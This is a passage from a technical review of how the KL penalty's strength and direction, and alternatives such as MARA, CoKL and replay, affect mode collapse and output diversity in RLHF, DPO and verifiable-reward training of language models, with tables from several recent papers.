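They also say that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty, provided the objective is still expected reward. But a KL penalty changes the objective, and it adds a pull back towards the reference odds. Once errors are rare, this pull changes the log-odds at a rate of

2β × π(1) × π(2) × (distance from the reference log-odds).

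The pull back toward the reference odds is weak when β is small, and it weakens as either answer becomes rare. At a given distance from the reference odds, it is 25 times weaker when the split between the two answers is 99 to 1 than when it is even. Suppose the reference odds are 3 to 1, the current odds are 5 to 1, and 1% of answers are wrong. The push apart is then roughly 40 times as strong as the pull back at β = 0.001, but only slightly stronger at β = 0.03.

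A policy can therefore overshoot the reference odds and return to them slowly. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this can happen even with exact gradients and a fixed reference model. Its example has two rewarded responses and at least 64 unrewarded ones. As the probability of the unrewarded responses falls, the policy's expected reward rises steadily, but one rewarded response becomes exponentially more likely than the other. The theorem gives a lower bound on the number of steps needed to recover from this imbalance.

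Real training also estimates its gradients from small samples, and this noise can make one answer more likely than another even when they start out equal. Suppose 1 and 2 are equally likely and a group of eight responses contains six correct ones. The six will split three and three only 31% of the time. Otherwise, GRPO reinforces one number more than the other, although both earned the same reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likens this to genetic drift, in which chance alone changes how common a gene is, and finds that the typical fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the group size. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives a similar drift and concludes that it continues until one or a few correct solutions dominate.

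*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated GRPO with three correct tokens. The policy collapsed to one of them even from a uniform start, and an uneven start made the collapse faster and more predictable. Once a token was too rare to appear in the samples, it could not recover. The 1-or-2 runs fit this account well, since a base model that favoured 1 would usually, but not always, collapse to 1 during training.

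Sinha and colleagues tested the effect in a grid where 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 led to outcome B, with the same reward for both. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both outcomes early in training, but ended up choosing A nearly 100% of the time. If training had made all 42 paths equally likely, the policy would have reached A five times as often as B.

To fix this, they divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. If six of eight answers are 1 and two are 2, each 1 gets a reward of 1.33 and each 2 gets 4, which cancels the advantage of being common. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model this way, with a KL penalty, on three reasoning tasks with many valid solutions. The share of valid solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44% on one task, from 32% to 90% on another and from 10% to 61% on the third. The method requires a way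 to tell when two responses count as the same outcome. Long chat responses almost never match exactly, so each would count as its own outcome and the correction would have no effect.

### Forward and reverse KL

Many researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence instead. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, which textbooks call "mode-seeking" because it hardly penalises a policy for leaving out text that the reference model makes likely. SuperHF uses the forward KL, which they call "mass-covering" because it penalises such omissions heavily.

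The standard example is fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two separate peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this difference arises because a single bell curve can't match the target. When they gave each output its own adjustable probability, minimising either divergence recovered both peaks. Each divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a sufficiently flexible model has the same best fit under either.

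Dymetman doubts that language models are always that flexible, and gives a small example. The outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy has access only to the previous token, so it chooses the third without access to the first. It therefore cannot represent the ideal policy, which would spread its probability over all nine correct sequences, and it can be almost always correct only by concentrating on a few of them. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them.

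This can't explain the 1-or-2 result, because any language model can split its probability between two tokens in any ratio. It may matter more for long outputs, where keeping many valid solutions requires the model to coordinate its choices across hundreds of tokens.

GX-Chen and colleagues also separate two roles of KL that are easy to confuse. A policy trained with the usual penalty approaches its target by minimising a reverse KL to that target. Replacing the penalty with a forward KL to the reference model does not make training minimise a forward KL to the same target. It changes the target itself, which becomes

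target(y) = β × ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the three-response example from the first section, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 under the usual penalty nearly eliminates A, although A is almost as good as B. With a forward penalty, the same change lowers A's probability from 21% to 2.5%, and lowering β to 0.001 reduces it to 0.25%. A's probability falls much more slowly under the forward penalty, but B still gets almost all the probability when β is small. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds under both penalties. A forward penalty alone did not solve the problem in the 1-or-2 task either.

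Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, are more optimistic than GX-Chen and colleagues about changing the divergence when training on checkable answers. Both could be right, since a gentler penalty can preserve more variety without guaranteeing that the model keeps every good answer.

### Changing the divergence in DPO

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to a family of divergences by changing the formula for a response's reward and keeping the rest of the loss the same. In ordinary DPO the reward is β log u, where u is the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. Forward KL gives −β/u, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, gives β log(2u/(1 + u)).

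This small change greatly changes how far the policy must move. To fit a 90% preference at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO must multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 3.5 billion. With forward KL, the loss reaches the same value if the preferred response keeps its reference probability and the rejected one falls to 1/23 of its own. Raising the preferred response's probability instead lowers the loss very little, because −β/u can never exceed zero.

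Wang and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF, the chat dataset that Slocum and colleagues later used, and drew 25 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1. The α-divergences in the table lie between reverse KL (α = 0) and forward KL (α = 1). They measured accuracy on preference pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct two-word sequences |
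|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most variety, but its accuracy was barely better than guessing. Jensen-Shannon reduced accuracy very little, but it also added almost no variety. It beat reverse KL when GPT-4 compared their answers on MT-Bench, so accuracy on preference pairs did not reliably predict response quality.

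The table has one model for each divergence, and the same β does not constrain the policy equally under all of them. Some of the extra variety under forward KL probably comes from fitting the preferences less closely, which a larger β in ordinary DPO might also achieve. Sampling temperature affected variety more than the choice of divergence did. Raising it from 1 to 1.4 increased ordinary DPO's share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.151 to 0.657, although sampling at high temperatures can also produce nonsense.

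### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty and changing the rewards, so that every good answer is equally likely at the optimum. They call this Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled responses, it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold. Responses with rewards at or above it count as good.
2. Among the good responses, find the one with the highest reference probability. This is the anchor, z.
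3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β log(ref(z)/ref(y)).
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

The less likely a good response is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. In the three-response example, a threshold of 0.95 counts A and B as good but not C. A is the anchor because its reference probability is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for B. A keeps its reward of 1.0. At β = 0.1, B's reward becomes 1.0 + 0.1 × log(0.5/0.3), or 1.051. Dividing the bonus by β gives log(0.5/0.3), which exactly offsets B's lower reference probability.

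| β | Training | A | B | C | Expected original reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 1.156 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | MARA | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 1.086 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | Ordinary | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 | 1.200 | about 0 |
| 0.01 | MARA | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0 | 1.100 | 0.69 |

With MARA, a small β removes bad responses but keeps the variety among good ones. However, B's reward falls from 1.2 to 1.051, because MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold. The trade-off between quality and variety now depends on the threshold instead of β.

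In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned to give both answers at nearly equal rates while still using the correct format. This complicates the explanation based on training dynamics. For good answers, MARA's bonus and the KL penalty together pull the model towards equal probabilities, as strongly as the ordinary penalty pulls it towards the reference odds at the same distance from its target. If noise and reinforcement of the more common answer had simply overwhelmed the ordinary pull, they should often have overwhelmed MARA's too.

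The base model may have already favoured one answer, so ordinary runs needed less change to lose the rarer one. Alternatively, the training code may have normalised rewards within each group, as GRPO does. When every response in a group is correct, ordinary rewards are identical and produce no update, but normalisation would turn MARA's tiny bonuses into large ones. Training MARA and the ordinary method from a base model with even odds would help tell these explanations apart.

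### MARA in chat

Chat responses have no fixed set of correct answers, so GX-Chen and colleagues took the threshold from the upper part of each batch's reward scores. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They compared their method with GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. They then drew ten responses to each prompt in a curated set from NoveltyBench and scored quality with a second reward model not used in training.

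| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | N-gram diversity | Embedding distance | Distinct responses out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

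MARA had the best scores from the second reward model and the highest n-gram diversity. It did worse on embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning. The reverse KL version had the lowest score, 0.186, and the forward KL version only matched GRPO. These differences are within the standard errors of about 0.008, but all four trained models scored clearly below the original model's 0.220, so MARA did not restore the variety in meaning that training removed.

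The count of distinct responses is more favourable, though the standard errors are about 0.25. The reverse KL version's lead over GRPO could easily be chance, but the forward KL version's lead of 0.66 is suggestive. The published training settings don't include β, so it is hard to judge how strongly the penalty acted in any of these runs.

MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than ideas, which may explain why wording became more varied but meaning did not. One idea can have millions of acceptable wordings, and MARA gives a bonus to each unlikely wording that passes the threshold, so an idea with many wordings can take most of the probability. The bonus can also become very large for long texts. If the log-probabilities of two good responses differ by 120 nats under the reference model, the less likely one gains 12 points of reward at β = 0.1. A bonus this large could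 do a lot of damage if the reward model scores strange text above the threshold.

A drug design test showed a similar pattern. GX-Chen and colleagues applied MARA to a model that writes molecules as strings of characters, rewarding molecules that bind to a target protein and can be synthesised. On one task, MARA found 6,834 different high-reward molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. MARA's molecules fell into 59 structurally separate groups, compared with 67 for the standard method, but results varied enough between runs that this difference may be due to chance.

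## Weak or absent KL penalties in training on checkable answers

In the 1-or-2 experiment, models usually lost one of two equally good answers despite a KL penalty. Many teams that train models on mathematics and code use a very small penalty or none at all. The objective is the same as in preference optimisation, except that a program scores each answer, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. There is no reward model to exploit, so overoptimisation is less of a worry, though a model can still exploit a faulty checker. All correct answers also earn the same reward, so at the optimum a smaller β does not favour one of them over another, yet in practice the model's answers often become less varied.

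### How β went from 0.04 to zero

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO with reward models in mind, arguing that scoring each response relative to its group suits them because they learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. It puts the KL term in the loss instead of the reward, which keeps the advantages simple to calculate. It used a β of 0.04, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives as an example of the values common with verifiable rewards. The 2026 paper uses β = 1 as a severe stress test, whereas in preference optimisation that value carries raters' preferences over unchanged.

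The reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also used GRPO with a KL term in the loss, with a β of 0.001 according to Lu, Huang and colleagues in *PrAg-PO* (2026). DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, all from 2025, removed the term. Lu and colleagues summarise the argument for removing it as being that the penalty may limit reasoning by keeping the model too close to its reference. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) left it out for simplicity and to save memory, since the penalty needs a second model's probability for every token. Lu and colleagues describe dropping the penalty as common practice, and their own method drops it too. Some teams still keep a small penalty, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a coefficient of 0.001 when training language models on GSM8K.

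These reasons concern accuracy and convenience, not variety. A theoretical argument also supports a weak penalty, because a model can become accurate without moving far from the reference model. Dymetman shows that the smallest KL divergence at which a policy is always correct is −log of the reference model's success rate. That is 0.7 nats for a success rate of 50%, 2.3 nats for 10% and 4.6 nats for 1%. By comparison, the 2019 team allowed 10 nats for a 24-token continuation.

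At β = 0, however, the objective no longer rewards a policy for keeping the reference model's odds between correct answers. A policy that repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives a thousand different correct answers, and the training process determines which policy results. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that models usually stay near their starting point even without a penalty, because training rarely runs to convergence.

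### Accuracy with and without the penalty

Lu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 8,523 competition mathematics problems. They compared GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.001 against a version of DAPO without one. Average accuracy per question was higher without the penalty for all three models (49.6% against 48.4%, 57.6% against 56.5%, and 60.7% against 54.1%). The DAPO version also used a looser limit on upward updates, so the penalty may explain only part of the difference.

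The paper that introduces PrAg-PO also tested GRPO at β = 0.04 over a longer run. Training collapsed later, but accuracy was much lower than with PrAg-PO, which has no KL penalty. PrAg-PO mixes 13 or 35 prompt templates during training and rewards the model for following each template's format. It kept improving for more than 2,000 steps, while Dr. GRPO and DAPO collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500.

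"Collapse" here means that accuracy drops sharply during long training, which is different from mode collapse. Entropy often spiked during these drops, whereas a model that settles on one answer has low entropy. The β = 0.04 run therefore provides evidence about stability and accuracy, but little about whether the penalty preserved variety.

The lower accuracy is hard to explain with the formula for the optimum. With rewards of 0 and 1, β = 0.04 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^25, or about 72 billion. A model that starts with a 1% success rate would then be wrong about once in 700 million answers. The drop in accuracy must come from something else, such as slower learning or poorer results on new problems. Lu and colleagues think the strong penalty restricted exploration.

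In other set-ups, removing the penalty hurt training. *Target Policy Optimization* trained models from scratch with GRPO on tasks that gave a reward only at the end of each attempt. GRPO worked as a baseline with β = 0.04, but with β = 0 its error rate rose during training. This penalty measured KL from the policy that generated the current batch of answers, not from a fixed reference model, so it limited how fast the policy moved but not how far it could eventually go.

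d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, saw a worse failure in a 7-billion-parameter model learning algebra without a KL penalty. Its pass@8 rose from 0.23 to 0.37, then fell to zero and stayed there. When they added a method that kept training the model on correct answers it had already found, pass@8 reached 0.74. There was only one run of each kind, but the result suggests that a model can need an anchor of some sort, and that it need not be a KL penalty.

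### Six values of β on tasks with many correct answers

The same group built ModeBench, a set of tasks with a checker that determines whether a model's answer is correct and, if so, which of the possible correct answers it is. In one task, the model chooses ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional targets, and different valid combinations count as different answers. In an algebra task, different sequences of steps to the same result count as different answers.

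They measure variety with pairwise correct-mode diversity, the chance that two correct responses to the same problem give different answers:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q(c)²,

where q(c) is the share of correct responses that give answer c. This is 1 minus the collision probability, calculated over correct responses only. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores 0. An even split between two answers scores 0.5, and a 90 to 10 split scores 0.18. Unlike pass@k, PCMD does not rise just because a model becomes more accurate.

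D'Aliberti and colleagues found that training without a KL penalty reduced PCMD. The average fall was about 99% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the tasks where they could measure it, and 51% to 65% for the two larger models, which have 1 and 3 billion parameters. They attribute the loss to the feedback Sinha and colleagues described, which favours answers that are already common.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using Dr. GRPO with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For comparison, they used a replay method with no KL penalty. It stores one example of each different correct answer the model finds during training, then keeps training on all the stored answers with equal weight. The table compares replay with the largest β.

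| Task | Method | PCMD | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack planning | β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Snack planning | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| Algebra | β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Algebra | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On snack planning, the penalty beat replay on both measures. The untrained model already had a PCMD of 0.91, so staying close to it preserved a lot of variety. On algebra, the penalty kept slightly more variety than replay, but the model trained with it solved only about a quarter as many problems.

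A difference in starting accuracy could produce this contrast. At β = 0.3, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.3), or about 28. That would raise a model from 30% correct to 92%, but a model that starts at 0.1% would reach only 2.7%, which gives a pass@8 of about 0.20. A β that is harmless on one task can therefore prevent most of the learning on another, even with the same model and reward scale.

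Across the three tasks where the starting model's PCMD was measurable, larger values of β generally kept more variety and lowered pass@8. A KL penalty that kept as much variety as replay gave lower accuracy on average, although it did better on snack planning and Python programming. This sweep shows the trade-off the formula predicts, unlike Kirk and colleagues' sweep on summaries.

Replay can also add variety that the starting model rarely showed, because the model trains as much on an answer it found once as on one it found a hundred times. It cannot help with answers the model never finds. It also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are different, which standard mathematics benchmarks lack because they check only the final result. Replay still helped on these benchmarks. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, Dr. GRPO alone lowered pass@32 from 0.875 to 0.767, while Dr. GRPO with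 replay lowered it only to 0.850.

### Why a small β can favour a few correct answers

When a network cannot represent the ideal mixture of correct answers, lowering β pushes it towards a few of them. Dymetman derives this by comparing the objective for two policies. The objective favours the more accurate one whenever

difference in accuracy > β × difference in KL from the reference model.

Suppose there are five possible answers, three of them correct, and the reference model is right half the time. A varied policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers. A narrow policy is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its responses. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the objective is higher for the varied policy when β is above about 0.064 and higher for the narrow one when β is below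 that. At β = 0.001, the narrow policy's extra 0.78 nats lower the objective by less than a thousandth of the reward for a correct answer, so even an accuracy gain of 0.1 percentage points outweighs them.

An unrestricted policy could be both fully accurate and fully varied, but the restricted three-token model from the previous section could not. Dymetman trained it from eight random reference models. At β = 0.02, the trained policies were right 99.6% of the time on average, but their entropy was only 0.23 nats. In the main example, the ideal mixture of the nine correct sequences had an entropy of about 2.0 nats.

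Turning one of these policies into the ideal mixture would require moving 70% of its probability to other sequences. The closest policy that Dymetman found for the same restricted model would require moving only 36%. Dymetman concludes that the objective, and not just the model's limits, caused the collapse. But variety reduced accuracy in this model. A policy trained to cover the ideal mixture by minimising the forward KL was right only 43% of the time, so a developer who needs correct answers might reasonably prefer a collapsed policy.

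Dymetman calls the link between a small β and mode collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Even a version of the toy model flexible enough to represent the ideal mixture collapsed when training used a small β from the start. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so lowering β in stages may preserve more variety than setting it low at once.

### Self-distillation and the limits of β

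In self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher is a copy of the model with a correct solution in its prompt. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, which gives feedback on every token instead of a single score for the whole answer.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied the case where the correct solutions come from the student's own attempts. With a fixed teacher and a KL penalty of weight β, they derive the optimum

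target(y) = ref(y) × exp(S(y)/(1 + β)) / Z.

S(y) measures how much a correct solution in the prompt raises the log-probability of y, averaged over the solutions used. It is larger for answers that resemble those solutions, most of which come from the student's most common answers. Two correct answers can therefore have different values of S, although a checker would give both the same reward.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A three times as often as B, and seeing a solution makes A four times as likely and B twice as likely. The odds of A over B rise from 3 to 6 with no penalty, to 5.8 at β = 0.04, and to 4.2 at β = 1. The penalty divides the log of the twofold increase by 1 + β instead of β, so the values that reasoning recipes use barely affect the odds.

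The formula implies that a very large β would keep the original odds if the teacher stayed fixed, but in practice the teacher changes with the student. Nicolicioiu and colleagues simulated this with 100 possible actions and two separate groups of rewarded ones. Self-distillation collapsed to one group at every β they tried, because the more common group supplied more of the teacher's examples and so became more common still. GRPO kept both groups at any β above zero.

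They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs whose nodes belonged to categories such as birds or fruits. All methods included a KL penalty. Self-distillation did well on the first attempt, but further attempts solved few additional problems, and its paths used the fewest categories. It failed completely on a test set that blocked some routes. GRPO's paths were not very varied either until the researchers added a reward for taking different routes, so the KL penalty alone was not enough to make GRPO's paths diverse in this task.

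### Penalties that protect only correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty also holds a model to its mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this explicit by splitting the forward KL into three parts:

KL = accuracy part + q × correct part + (1 − q) × incorrect part,

where q is the reference model's success rate. The accuracy part penalises any change in the overall share of correct answers. The other two penalise changes in the relative probabilities of answers within the correct and incorrect groups. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the part that protects variety among correct answers gets a weight of only 0.01, while the part that preserves the mix of wrong answers gets 0.99.

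The paper's method, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), keeps only the correct answers from the reference model's distribution. Before training, the reference model answers a set of problems and a checker selects its correct answers. Training then makes these answers more likely and the current policy's correct answers less likely. The two effects cancel when the policy gives correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. For any β above zero, the optimal policy is always correct and keeps these proportions.

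The paper contrasts this with ordinary KL penalties, under which the best policy always makes some mistakes. With the usual reverse KL, the error rate is negligible at the β values used in reasoning recipes, but it is larger with the forward KL. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 is right 99.96% of the time with a reverse penalty and 91% of the time with a forward one.

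The researchers compared methods at about 96% accuracy in a small simulation with several correct actions per problem. With CoKL, 64 draws included more of the correct actions than with the entropy bonus or the other divergences. Their language-model experiments instead tested whether a model forgets mathematics when it later trains on chat. In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means no forgetting and 0 means as much forgetting as with no penalty. A chat score of 100 means the same improvement as with no penalty.

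| Model | Penalty | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reverse KL | 68 | 85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Forward KL | 71 | 93 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | CoKL | 72 | 101 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reverse KL | 26 | 102 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Forward KL | 73 | 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | CoKL | 75 | 101 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reverse KL | −340 | 78 |
| Qwen3-4B | Forward KL | 45 | 102 |
| Qwen3-4B | CoKL | 46 | 104 |

Most of the gain in mathematics for the two larger models came from replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL. CoKL added a little more and interfered less with learning chat. The score of −340 means the reverse penalty led to more forgetting than no penalty, though the scale exaggerates the difference if the unpenalised model forgot only a little. Training on the stored correct answers without the compensating term came within 2.5 points of CoKL's overall score at every model size.

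*The Choice of Divergence*, by Li and colleagues, proposes DPH-RL, which also replaces the reverse KL. They recommend a version based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence that does not need the reference model during training, so it takes about as much compute as GRPO. According to Dymetman, the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon versions of DPH-RL significantly improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k. This supports changing the divergence, though a forward penalty alone did not prevent collapse in the 1-or-2 task.

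CoKL and DPH-RL both depend on the original model's correct answers. CoKL discards any problem for which that model produced no correct answers, and Li and colleagues say a key limitation is that such answers are scarce on harder datasets. To get varied answers to problems the original model cannot solve, a developer needs a method such as replay, which collects new answers during training.

### Which lessons apply to preference rewards

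A developer cannot safely copy a β of 0.001 or zero from reasoning training into preference training. When a checker grades the answers, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most −log of the starting success rate, usually a few nats. With a learned reward and a very small β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, and the divergence approaches −log of that response's probability under the reference model. For a 200-token response averaging 1 nat per token, that is 200 nats, which is probably far outside the region where the reward model is reliable.

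The training process itself probably narrows a model's outputs under preference rewards too. ModeBench models lost variety even though every correct answer earned the same reward, and the same feedback can occur among equally good summaries or stories. Correcting the reward model's errors or the raters' biases would therefore not restore all the lost variety. A larger β could help, but only to the extent that the reference model's outputs are varied, as they were on snack planning.

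Methods that protect correct answers are harder to transfer to chat because it has no checker. The CoKL paper suggests counting a response as correct if its reward model score passes a threshold, much as MARA does, but this brings back the reward model's errors. Replay would need a judge to decide whether two stories are really different.

In CoKL's chat experiment, the chat rewards came from a reward model, while the KL penalty applied only to a separate set of mathematics problems. A developer can therefore use a checker to protect existing skills during preference training without penalising every chat response for departing from the reference model. The chat responses would then need some other protection against losing variety.

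## Diversity of released models before and after preference training

Developers of open models often publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, so anyone can measure variety before and after preference training without training a model. These comparisons cover realistic training recipes and models of up to 70 billion parameters, which most sweeps of β do not. But none of them varies β, and in several the supervised stage, which has no KL penalty, removed at least as much variety as the preference stage.

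### Where the Tulu, Zephyr and Olmo models lost variety

Zhang and colleagues had checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model continue poems, and measured diversity by embedding distance. The base model scored 45.4%, the supervised model 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%. Supervised training accounts for 24.6 of the 34.6 points lost, but supervised training and DPO each removed about half of the remaining diversity. Some of the first drop is probably harmless, because off-topic or incoherent continuations also raise the base model's score.

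*The Alignment Tax*, by Mingyi Liu, compares smaller models by clustering ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions.

| Family | Stage | Questions with a single cluster | Average clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr, 7B | Supervised | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr, 7B | DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | Supervised | 0.0% | 9.02 |
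| Tulu 3, 8B | DPO, then verifiable rewards | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The table only weakly supports Liu's conclusion that DPO, not supervised training, caused the collapse. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% in Zephyr is five questions out of 200, and its average number of clusters fell by almost the same amount in each of the two stages. In Tulu 3, the average number of clusters rose after the supervised stage. Liu cites the statistical significance of that change as evidence against DPO, although the change is in the opposite direction.

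Token entropy fits the conclusion better. In Zephyr, it fell from 1.18 nats per token to 1.06 after supervised training, then to 0.78 after DPO, so DPO accounts for about 70% of the total fall.

The paper gives β = 0.1 for both families, but Tulu 3's own recipe used β = 5 with the length-normalised loss. That is a weaker penalty on long responses, yet Tulu 3 lost less variety. This doesn't refute the formula for the optimum, because the base models, preference data and later training also differ, but it does show how easily other differences can outweigh β.

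Karouzos and colleagues made a closer comparison within the Olmo 3 family, following three training lines that started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
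| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line's supervised data came from only two teacher models. The Instruct line started from the Think line's supervised checkpoint and continued on data from more sources, which restored about 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed nearly six times as much variety from Instruct as from Think. If both runs used the β of 5 that *Olmo 3* documents, the coefficient cannot explain the difference. Karouzos and colleagues believe Think had already collapsed, so DPO had little left to remove. The preference data also differed, since the Instruct line included multi-turn conversations and extra pairs judged by GPT models.

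The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, yet variety changed by only 4 to 7 points. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty, among other changes, might raise the final level of variety. This inference is risky because the RL-Zero models may have kept their variety by learning less. They answered only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that training without a penalty removed more than half of the variety among correct answers.

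### One cluster for 40% to 79% of questions

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites Liu's *The Alignment Tax* for tracing collapse to preference training and for finding that answers form a single cluster of meaning on 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. These two results come from different models. The 40% to 79% range comes from testing a finished model on all 790 questions, while the share never exceeded 4% in the comparison of training stages.

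The range reflects two ways of grouping answers. Counting answers as the same when they share enough two-character sequences gives 40%, and comparing embeddings gives 79%. Liu also cut answers off at 40 tokens, which can give a much higher figure than a longer limit. On 50 of the questions, Qwen3-14B's answers formed a single cluster by the two-character measure 32% of the time at 40 tokens, but only 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200.

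The embedding figure deserves particular caution. Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers formed a single cluster on 1% of 200 questions by the two-character measure, but on 78% or 92% of 50 questions by embeddings, depending on the embedding network. The two networks hardly agreed on which questions had few clusters (a correlation of 0.03). Liu treats this low correlation as independent confirmation, but it could equally mean that the clusters are unreliable. The paper also reports that the two-character figure rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required to merge two answers rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter rule cannot merge more answers, so either those figures or the description of the rule must be wrong.

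A comparison within the Qwen family is more convincing. By the same two-character measure, Qwen3-14B's base model produced a single cluster on 1% of 200 questions, and the finished model did so on 28.5%. The average number of clusters per question fell from 9.3 to 3.6. Qwen has not published an intermediate checkpoint, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this loss came from supervised training and how much from preference training, or attribute it to β.

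### Repeated names in stories

Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured how often models reuse character names. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each built around five pictograms. For each model, they calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from all its stories had the same name.

When nothing was done to prevent repetition, the chance that two characters shared a name averaged 7.3%, the same as if a model chose evenly among about 14 names. It was 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. On average, a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Ordinary popularity does not explain this, since Leo accounted for 16.6% of characters in French stories but 0.7% of births in the French civil registry.

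Asking the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning each model's 20 most common names worked better, but other names became common in place of some of them, and Gemma used Hemlock 44 times. The most effective approach was to have the model write a story with placeholders for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities, as in Verbalized Sampling. This alone reduced the chance of a match by 89%. Also rejecting names that had become too common brought the reduction to 95%, which shows that the models could produce many other names.

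These figures are hard to connect to β. They pool stories written from different pictograms and in different languages, so they partly measure variety across prompts, whereas the formula for the optimum applies to one prompt at a time. The names may also come from the training data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a recurring pattern of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. If stories like these are in the supervised data, the reference model will already give Elias a high probability, and a larger β would help keep it high.

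### GPT-4's calibration

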